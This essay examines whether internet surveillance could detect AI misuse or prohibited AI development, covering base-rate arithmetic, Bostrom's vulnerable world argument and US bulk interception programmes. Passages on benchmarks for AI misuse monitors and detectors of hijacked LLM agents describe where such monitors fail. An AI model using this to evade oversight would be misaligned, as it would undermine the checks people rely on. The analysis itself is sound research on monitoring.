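# Surveillance of internet traffic as a way to detect AI misuse

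## What a network observer can see, and why rare misuse is hard to pick out

Surveillance of internet traffic means collecting and analysing data as it passes between computers. States do it themselves or oblige telephone and internet companies to do it for them, and they have long used it against terrorists, spies and ordinary criminals. Some people who work on AI policy now argue that it could also be used against AI misuse and prohibited AI development. AI misuse is the use of an AI model for a harmful or illegal purpose, such as fraud, hacking or making abuse images. Prohibited development is training or holding an AI system that a law or treaty forbids, whatever its owner does with it.

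Misuse and prohibited development leave very different traces. Someone who misuses a chatbot sends a few pages of text to the same address as millions of people with harmless questions. A developer who trains a large forbidden model needs a building full of specialised chips, and enough electricity to run them, for weeks or months. (Training builds a model from data; running the finished model is inference.) Finding misuse therefore means searching through people and messages, while finding prohibited development mostly means looking for places and machines.

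### The path of one request

A person sends a question from a chatbot app on a phone. The phone looks up the numerical address of the company's server in the domain name system (DNS), the directory of the internet. It then contacts that address, and the two machines set up keys for TLS, the standard encryption between a user's device and a website or service. From then on, the question and the answer cross the network as unreadable data. The question travels through a mobile network, perhaps several other carriers, and a long-distance cable to a data centre, where the company's computers decrypt it, run the model and send back an encrypted reply.

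The internet provider can see a message's metadata, including the subscriber's name, the server's address, the time and the amount of data, but it cannot read the content, which here is the question. Usually it also knows the name of the service, because the message that opens a TLS connection carries the server's name in clear text. *ECH Deployment Considerations* (Campling, 2025) points out that equipment along the route can read that name and act on it, for instance to enforce a security policy. This is a simple case of deep packet inspection, in which network equipment examines more of the passing data than its address in order to identify or block it. When traffic is encrypted, such equipment has little else to go on apart from sizes and timing, from which traffic analysis can sometimes infer what the data is about.

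Even the server's name may be hidden. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard from March 2026, lets the phone send an innocuous server name unencrypted and the real one encrypted. An observer can then tell which hosting provider handles the connection, but not which of its sites the user wants to reach. Rescorla and colleagues caution that an unencrypted DNS lookup or the server's numerical address can still reveal the destination. The standard would therefore do little to hide the use of a chatbot that has its own addresses, but a good deal more if the chatbot shares a host with thousands of other sites.

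A state agency can install a network tap, a device that copies or records the data passing through a cable. The agency gets the same encrypted data as an internet provider, but from many providers at once. It has no subscriber list, so it must ask the provider who was using a given address at a given time. Neither the agency nor the provider can see that a user is contacting an AI company when the user reaches the model through another company's product. For example, a question typed into a shop's online assistant goes to the shop's servers, which pass it on to the AI company.

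The AI company decrypts the traffic it receives, so it can read the question, the answer, the account details and any earlier conversations it has kept. A state can get the same information by legal order. End-to-end encryption, which only the communicating parties can undo, ordinarily does not change this. It stops a messaging company from reading what two friends write to each other, whereas a chatbot company is itself one of the communicating parties, and its computers need the text to answer it.

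Someone with access to the phone itself, such as a parent, an employer or a state that requires certain software, can see the question before encryption and the answer after decryption. Client-side scanning uses this access to check messages or images before they are encrypted. At the other end, someone monitoring the building where the model runs can measure its electricity use, its heat or the total volume of data on its lines. A training run that lasts for months might show up in these measurements, but one question among millions makes no visible difference to them.

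The distinction between content and metadata also matters in law. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, does not cover the number a caller dials or the time and length of the call, because the caller has already given these to the telephone company. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) assesses counterterrorism programmes that search large stores of data. According to one view it describes, the government came to use a rule for requests about particular suspects to obtain data on millions of people it had no reason to single out.

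### Careless offenders and careful ones

Each of these kinds of monitoring can be judged by whether it detects misuse by people who don't try to hide it, and whether it makes hiding harder for people who do.

A fraudster who asks a mainstream chatbot for help from an account in his own name leaves evidence in the company's records, and monitoring there has a fair chance of finding it. A more careful fraudster might use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, so that no request crosses the network. If switching is easy, monitoring changes which model he uses but doesn't hinder the fraud. Arrest figures won't show this, because they include only the people the police caught. The 2008 National Research Council report makes the same point about terrorism, that it is practically impossible to be sure a system has missed someone until that person acts.

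Forcing offenders to change their methods can still be useful. The National Research Council committee argued that terrorists learn from past successes and failures, so a programme that drives them to new and unproven methods puts them at a significant disadvantage. Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on security technology, went further in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), arguing that avoidance creates more chances for mistakes and can itself be conspicuous. For example, British forces who set up a roadblock against the IRA would often watch the side roads too, to see who turned off. These benefits depend on the offenders' new method being worse or more visible than the one it replaces. The committee assessed a detection method by how easily an adversary can defeat it compared with the other methods available, and how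 much of its effectiveness then remains.

A screening device can also deter people without detecting anything. The committee imagined a metal detector that contains only a buzzer, which goes off at random for 30 percent of visitors. Guards who search those visitors will find about 30 percent of the weapons, the same as if they chose people at random themselves. The machine may still keep some armed people away, as long as nobody knows how it works.

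### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a monitor flags most careless offenders. An investigator who receives an alarm still needs to know how likely it is that the flagged person did anything wrong. That depends heavily on how rare the misuse is, which the monitor's designer does not control.

Four terms are enough to work it out. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all monitored people who are in fact misusers. Recall, *r*, is the share of misusers that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent people that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are misusers, and it is what the investigator wants. In a population of *N* people there are *Np* misusers, of whom the detector flags *Npr*. There are *N*(1 − *p*) innocent people, of whom it flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f*. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, and *N* cancels:

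precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and it applies to any detector. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses it to show that precision collapses as the base rate approaches zero. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, uses it to restate the monitors' results at the base rate they would face in deployment.

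If an AI service has one billion users and one in a million is a serious misuser, there are 1,000 misusers. A detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would be very good for software that judges human intentions from text, would flag 900 of them. It would also flag about one million other users. Its precision would be 900 divided by roughly 1,000,900, or about 0.09 percent, which means about 1,100 innocent people flagged for every real misuser. If each case took ten minutes to check, reviewing them all would keep about a hundred reviewers busy for a year.

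A flagged user is hundreds of times more likely to be a misuser than a user picked at random, but is still very unlikely to be one, because the starting odds were a million to one against. Better recall hardly helps. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught all 1,000 misusers would have a precision of only 0.1 percent. Lowering the false-positive rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be true, false alarms must fall to 900 among the 999,999,000 users who are not misusers, a false-positive rate of about 0.9 in a million. As a rule of thumb, to reach that precision with recall near 100 percent, the false-positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate.

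The example applies the 0.1 percent error rate once to each user. If the detector instead classified every message at the same error rate, and errors fell at random, an innocent person who sent 1,000 messages a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm in that year.

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Each break-in affected ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records were evidence of one. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be true. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve a rate of 1 in 100,000 while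 still catching at least half of the intrusions, and expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them.

The same arithmetic explains why a tool can be useful in an investigation but poor at screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied one hypothetical lie detector, more accurate than any in the field, to two groups of 10,000 people. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed the test were guilty, depending on the threshold for failing. Among security staff, ten of them spies, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who failed were innocent. The base rate made more difference than either the test's accuracy or the threshold. Internet records can likewise help an officer learn whom a known suspect contacted, but they are of very little use for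 finding suspects in the first place.

Published scores for AI monitors can hide how hard rare misuse is to pick out, because test sets need many harmful cases. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In the part where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, 582 of the 1,165 basic transcripts are harmful. Because misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark, they leave out scores that depend on the proportion of harmful transcripts and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 percent of harmless ones. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but the same false-alarm rate across a billion users could produce up to 100 million false alarms.

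*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows that when few agents have been taken over by an attacker, most of a detector's alerts can be false. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88 percent of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80 percent of attacks, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks were 2 percent of cases. When attacks were 0.1 percent of cases, only 0.4 percent of its alerts were correct. At the 2 percent rate, 11.7 percent of alerts were correct when the harmless cases were ordinary activity, and 3.9 percent when they were harder cases that detectors tend to mistake for attacks. Monitoring for AI misuse would also involve hard cases, such as security researchers, crime novelists and toxicology students.

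A detector with high recall can also miss all the careful misusers, who matter most. If 900 of the 1,000 misusers are careless and 100 are careful, a detector that catches all the careless ones and none of the careful ones still has 90 percent recall.

### Looking twice

The usual reply is that nobody would act on a single alarm. Taipale gave the Senate an example much like the one above, in which a classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time screens 300 million people, 3,000 of them real targets, and raises about 300,000 false alarms. He called it naive to reject data mining on that basis, since real systems work in stages, and each stage looks more closely at only what the previous one flagged.

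In the best case, a second stage greatly improves precision. It examines only the roughly one million flagged users, of whom 0.09 percent are misusers, compared with one in a million in the original population. If the second detector has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 810 of the 900 misusers and only about 1,000 of the million innocent people. Precision rises to about 45 percent, while recall falls from 90 to 81 percent.

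The result depends on the assumption about errors. The million innocent people on the list are there because something about them looked like misuse. If the second detector examines the same text, or learned from the same examples, it will probably make many of the same mistakes. The table keeps the second detector's recall at 90 percent and varies only how often it wrongly confirms a false alarm.

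| Share of false alarms the second stage confirms | Misusers left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| 1% | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 810 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 810 | about 500,000 | 0.16% |

A useful second stage therefore needs different evidence, such as payment records or an interview, and each new kind intrudes further on the lives of people who are nearly all innocent. Human reviewers are not necessarily independent either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who sort images of blood cells, describes how reviewers answer "no" more often when real cases are rare, and so miss more of them. Reviewers who work under the same conditions also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion corrects fewer of them than one would expect.

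Taipale's optimism has some support. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that most technical critiques of such systems rested on simplistic assumptions, and they simulated a more realistic design. Jensen reported that both its accuracy and its effect on privacy could improve substantially. But this system was hypothetical, and Taipale said that real ones needed more research. The gains he described also depend on terrorists working in groups. Links from one confirmed member can lead back to others whom an earlier stage missed, and a suspicious person with no suspicious contacts can be dropped. That helps much less against one person alone with a chatbot. The 2008 National Research Council report observed that, in a search for groups, such a person is either a lone wolf or a false positive.

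Some misuse is more common than one in a million, and how rare it is matters as much as the technology used to detect it. Banks are very successful at detecting card fraud with automated pattern-matching. The National Research Council committee explained that this success does not carry over to terrorism because companies have fairly complete data, often find out afterwards which alarms were right, and can clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Detecting mass-produced AI fraud is like detecting card fraud, but finding a single user who wants help with a weapon is more like finding a terrorist.

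Prohibited development is a different case because there are far fewer large data centres to monitor than people. If inspectors monitored 1,000 of them, one of which was training a forbidden model, the detector from the example (90 percent recall, 0.1 percent false positives) would produce an average of 0.9 true alarms and about one false alarm, few enough for a team to visit every flagged site. But the inspectors would first need to know where all 1,000 data centres were.

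## Bostrom's case for universal surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks how a society could survive an invention that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He concludes that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. His examples come mostly from nuclear physics and biology, and AI appears mainly as the software that does the surveillance. People who argue about AI bans have since used his scenario, usually as a warning.

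### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn. It has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

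Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. A ban on glass would not have removed all the pieces already scattered across the landscape. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

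The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

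- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. These few are the "apocalyptic residual".

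Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and sees a continuum of positions between the two. Nielsen long took the friendly view for granted, but now doubts that open research into everything can go on forever. He also points out that the laws of physics alone do not settle the question. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, so a good vaccine could turn a black ball grey.

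The case for surveillance rests mainly on what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. The apocalyptic residual is his term for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The more damage each use does, the harder a technology can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a disease that killed billions with the same effort, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

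Better domestic surveillance does little when the danger comes from governments with strong incentives to attack or race each other, and Bostrom thinks it could make things worse. He lists AI as a possible source of that kind of danger. A race between states to build a dangerous AI system would therefore call for the other half of his remedy, a global authority strong enough to restrain them.

### Why lesser measures fall short

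Bostrom considers several milder responses to a Type-1 vulnerability. Censorship can delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but other people will rediscover it. Restricting materials works only when the materials are scarce. It has worked for nuclear weapons because plutonium remains hard to produce and under international control. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude bomb alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. Glass and batteries cannot be controlled as plutonium is. Deterrence fails because some people would go ahead even if certain to be caught.

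Making people less destructive would reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, this halving removes 5 to 10 percent of the risk, which matches his own estimate.

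The same reasoning applies to partial surveillance. A system that stopped half of all attempts would also remove only 5 to 10 percent of the risk, and one that stopped 90 percent would remove between a sixth and a third. On these assumptions, a monitor that catches only careless people is of fairly little use against this kind of threat, even if it works well against fraud.

### The High-tech Panopticon

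Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom writes in a note that the Orwellian name is deliberate.

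Encryption would not protect people from this system, because the authorities could see what they type and what appears on their screens. Client-side scanning gets around encryption in the same way, but it monitors a single device rather than the whole room that the tag covers.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on the year and on how one measures GDP. Nominal GDP converts each country's output at market exchange rates, while GDP at purchasing power parity adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With rounded figures for population and output, the sums are:

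| Year | Population | Total cost | Share of nominal GDP | Share of GDP at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | about 1.2% | about 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | just under 1% | about 0.55% |

When he published the claim, it was true only at purchasing power parity. It is now also true in nominal terms, though only just. The nominal measure is probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips that countries buy at world prices. But $140 is what he supposes the cost might fall to, not an estimate of what the system would cost today. The burden would also be much heavier in poor countries. In a country that produces less than $1,000 per head, $140 is over 14 percent of output, so richer countries would have to cover much of the bill or leave gaps in the system.

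Staffing would not be the main difficulty. If the software flagged one wearer in a thousand each day and each check took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle the eight million daily alarms. The average person would face a check about once every three years.

### How reliable it would have to be

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If each of them made one attempt, and a single success would devastate civilisation, a surveillance system would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 80,000 to keep the expected number of successes below 0.1. It would have to stop more than 99.998 percent of attempts. At a miss rate of one in 80,000, the chance of at least one success is still nearly 10 percent. If 8,000 new attempts came every year, that rate would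 allow about one success per decade.

The requirement is looser if each attack destroys only a city. A civilisation that could survive ten such attacks could let one attempt in 800 through. The detector of hijacked AI agents described earlier falls far short of even this requirement, because it missed one attack in five.

A system that must miss almost no plotters will also accuse many innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even keeping to that number would require the system to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

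### Applying the argument to software

Bostrom says the feasibility of such policing depends on how long the destructive act takes, how observable it is, and whether the authorities can distinguish it from behaviour they want to allow. AI misuse is hard to police on all three counts. Someone can send a request to a chatbot in seconds, which leaves an officer almost no time to intervene. A camera around the user's neck would record what the user types, but a program can go on working for days with nobody in the room, so the authorities would have to monitor the computer as well as the person. And a security tester may look for a weakness in a network in just the way a criminal does, and the authorities couldn't tell from the screen whether the owner had given permission.

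Prohibited development better meets the first two conditions, at least while it needs large sites and long training runs. Distinguishing it from permitted work is harder, because from the outside a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a lawful model for millions of customers.

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, its strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other considerations may outweigh it. He does not recommend building the Panopticon, and he says expressly that he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments. He does argue that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, because the system would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. He also discusses building the capacity and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls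 "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits is dangerous in itself. As practical first steps, he suggests much narrower measures, such as tracking key biological equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and requiring biotech suppliers to know their customers.

### Objections and replies

One objection to Bostrom's argument is that very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do may lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither came close to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom has in mind. Perhaps mass destruction is harder than it looks, or ordinary policing already works. Bostrom replies that such weapons have so far been difficult to make, and a black ball would remove that difficulty. In a large enough population somebody will do almost anything, and the first attack would give others the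 idea. His reply is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether one person in a million would attempt such an attack, and how reliable the surveillance must be depends on that assumption. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, there would be 80 such people, and the system could miss one attempt in 800 instead of one in 80,000.

The number of people who want to destroy the world may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism makes some of its victims and followers want to see the world destroyed. If he is right, a surveillance state could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death.

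A novel is weak evidence of this effect's size. Under Bostrom's assumption about orders of magnitude, even doubling the apocalyptic residual would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the probability of devastation, but it would double the number of attempts the system had to stop.

Ćirković prefers mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. But the map would be dangerous too. Nielsen suggests that for some dangerous inventions, knowing what to look for may be almost enough to create them, and Bostrom likewise warns that risk assessment can reveal hazards to the wrong people.

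Bostrom accepts much of the more familiar worry about abuse of power. Universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life, and make everyone more guarded and conventional. He replies that several independent bodies could each have the power to veto the system's operation, and that officials could be limited to the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work.

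*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems enable authoritarian practices, finds that AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. It also stresses that such practices are not confined to authoritarian states, and notes that several US police departments have used software to predict crime. The lower cost of surveillance might make the Panopticon affordable for preventing catastrophe, but it also makes it affordable for a government with other aims.

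A single worldwide system would also create a single point of failure. Bostrom himself raises this objection to world government, arguing that if a pernicious ideology took it over, no rival state would remain to show a better way. A malicious person would have good reason to seek a job inside the surveillance system, and governments that trusted the system might neglect vaccines and other defences.

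Defenders can answer that surveillance need not replace those defences, and that each state could run its own system. But if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom calls it unacceptable for even one state to opt out, so every independently run system is a possible gap. Central control would close the gaps but make capture by the wrong people far more serious, and he doesn't show how to avoid both dangers at once.

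### Would an AI ban need a police state?

In 2023 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose used this kind of worry to argue against proposals to halt the development of advanced AI. Barnett considered an indefinite ban that delays the technology by more than ten years. He argued that a country that broke the ban might become enormously rich, and noted that states have not managed to eliminate tax havens, even though the reward for defecting there is much smaller.

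More people would also become able to break the ban as training got cheaper. Barnett suggested that 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) might eventually be enough to train a human-level system, and estimated the cost of that much computation at about $1 million. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress at that rate would cancel the increase. Better training methods cut costs even faster. In computer vision, the computation needed for a given result had halved roughly every nine months. If both trends continued, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about four years.

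Small groups produce many of those better methods and publish them in ordinary papers, so stopping them would mean policing what researchers write and say. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he was uncertain about this and did not accuse supporters of a ban of wanting such a state. Belrose argued that a ban by only some countries would drive research underground and into places with weaker safety rules. He also argued that the world government needed for a complete ban could become a permanent tyranny.

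Advocates of compute governance, which means controlling AI through the chips it needs, reply that nobody has to watch eight billion people. The most capable models come from a few large sites with thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make those chips. Inspectors could check the sites and track the chips without reading anyone's messages. They would learn little from a freedom tag that they could not learn more easily at the data centre.

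Supporters of a pause also doubt that it would end in tyranny, because states would probably abandon a ban before they accepted that much surveillance to enforce it. Barnett responded that an unenforceable policy is also a poor one to campaign for. That is a fair point against an indefinite ban, but it is weaker against a short one, on which he took no firm position.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how long watching a few large sites will be enough. It works only while dangerous models need such sites, and each fall in the cost of training means that smaller sites must be watched too. A ban could slow that process by limiting chip production, which inspectors can check at a handful of factories. Limiting research into better training methods would be far more intrusive, and Barnett's objection is hardest to answer there.

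## Bulk interception in the United States and what it found

The US government spent years collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and it still collects the messages of hundreds of thousands of foreigners. It built both programmes for counterterrorism and foreign intelligence, not to detect AI misuse. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency with five seats and access to classified files, has reviewed both. It found that the phone records produced almost nothing new, but that the foreigners' messages were valuable.

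### Phone records and contact chaining

The first programme rested on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, continuously collected the metadata of most Americans' calls. This metadata included the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, but not the conversations. The NSA wanted to use it to identify communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects.

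Analysts used a method called contact chaining, which began with a "seed", a phone number for which the NSA had a reasonable, specific suspicion of a link to terrorism. NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report* describes any number in contact with the seed as one hop away, and any number in contact with a one-hop number as two hops away. Until early 2014, analysts could follow contacts to a third hop. Analysts then looked through the results for numbers that deserved attention, such as one in contact with several suspects.

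Chains grow quickly. If every phone has *k* contacts that are not yet on the list, hop *h* from one seed adds *k*^*h* numbers. With 75 contacts each, the first hop adds 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third about 422,000. The NSA used roughly 300 seeds in 2012. Real chains are smaller because people share contacts, and NSA technicians also removed numbers that link thousands of unrelated people, such as voicemail services.

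The NSA said that it never searched the whole collection for suspicious patterns, and that every search began with a particular phone number. The agency therefore needed a known suspect before it could look for new ones, even though it held everyone's records.

The board recommended in 2014 that the government end the programme. It concluded that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots", according to *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. The board also examined a handful of investigations in detail and, according to freegovinfo.info, found none in which the programme had directly helped discover an unknown plot. In one case the programme had arguably identified an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant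 group al-Shabaab. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation. They thought counting thwarted plots was too narrow a test. Phone records can also show quickly that a suspect has no contacts in the United States, which frees investigators to work on something else. The majority accepted that this had some value but doubted that it justified collecting the whole country's calling records.

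Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one under the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two hops of a court-approved target. The NSA still received about 434 million records in 2018, when it had 11 targets.

The narrower programme yielded very little. When PCLOB assessed it in 2020, it found that the records had led to only 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to look into a person, but it took no further action. The other concerned a phone number and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The programme had cost $100 million over four years, or $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information.

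The NSA had also received records it had no legal right to hold. It deleted three years of data in 2018 because it could not separate the lawful records from the rest, and stopped collecting in early 2019.

The board attributed part of the low yield to changes in technology. People had moved many of their conversations from phone calls to internet apps, which a phone company's call records don't cover. Most of them weren't trying to hide from the NSA, so the programme missed careless people as well as careful ones.

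### Section 702 and its targets

The second programme is named after Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It collects content as well as metadata, but only by targeting particular foreigners outside the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the Section 702 procedure. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write rules for choosing targets, for handling Americans' information and for searching what the agencies collect. They submit the rules to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. If the court approves, the government can order American communications companies to help for up to a year. Analysts choose individual targets without the court's approval, and identify each one by something like an email address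 or phone number.

Most of the material comes from companies such as email providers, which can hand over readable messages because they hold the encryption keys. The NSA also collects internet traffic from the cables that carry it between countries, where it faces the same encryption as any other network observer.

The intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a review of official documents by the anoni.net community. The government's estimate was 89,138 in 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden disclosed the programme. Many foreigners of interest evidently kept using American services, although they could have known that the NSA might be reading their messages. The number of targets does not measure how much the agencies learned from each one.

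PCLOB found much stronger evidence for the value of the Section 702 programme than for that of collecting phone records. In its first report on Section 702, in July 2014, the board reviewed about 50 terrorism cases. In about 30 of them, the programme had provided the first clue to an unknown plot or operative. In most of the cases, the agencies had started by watching one person they already had reason to suspect.

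The best-known example is Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email address of a suspected al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when an unknown person in the United States wrote to it, urgently asking for advice on making explosives. The FBI, which had no earlier reason to suspect Zazi, identified him as the sender and stopped the attack.

The board reviewed the programme again in 2023. By then the agencies were also using it against hackers, weapons traffickers and hostile governments. The members disagreed about reforms, but according to Lawfare all five wanted Congress to renew the programme because of its value to national security.

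The government also often says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, a figure McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The figure indicates how much the agencies depend on the programme, but not how often the information changed a decision or prevented harm.

### Searches on Americans

The programme is not allowed to target Americans, but it collects their messages whenever they communicate with a target. Agencies can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The FBI made close to five million such searches between 2019 and 2022, according to the board's 2023 report, as cited by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. About 1.9 million of them came from a single 2021 investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure,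 and many of those were searches for possible victims.

Many other searches broke the rules. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 278,000 searches that failed to meet legal standards between 2020 and early 2022. FBI staff looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and crime victims. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, quotes the board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest alone "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021.

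The searches on Americans seem to have contributed much less than the rest of the programme. Fortune (2023) quoted the board's conclusion that the government had not shown them to have "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall". The FBI struggled to give the board examples of ordinary criminal investigations in which the searches had supplied something it could not have obtained elsewhere.

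The number of searches has since fallen steeply. By the FBI's current counting method, which gives lower totals than the one behind the five million figure above, there were 119,383 searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law in 2024, but the FBI's own changes had already started the decline. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, warned that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

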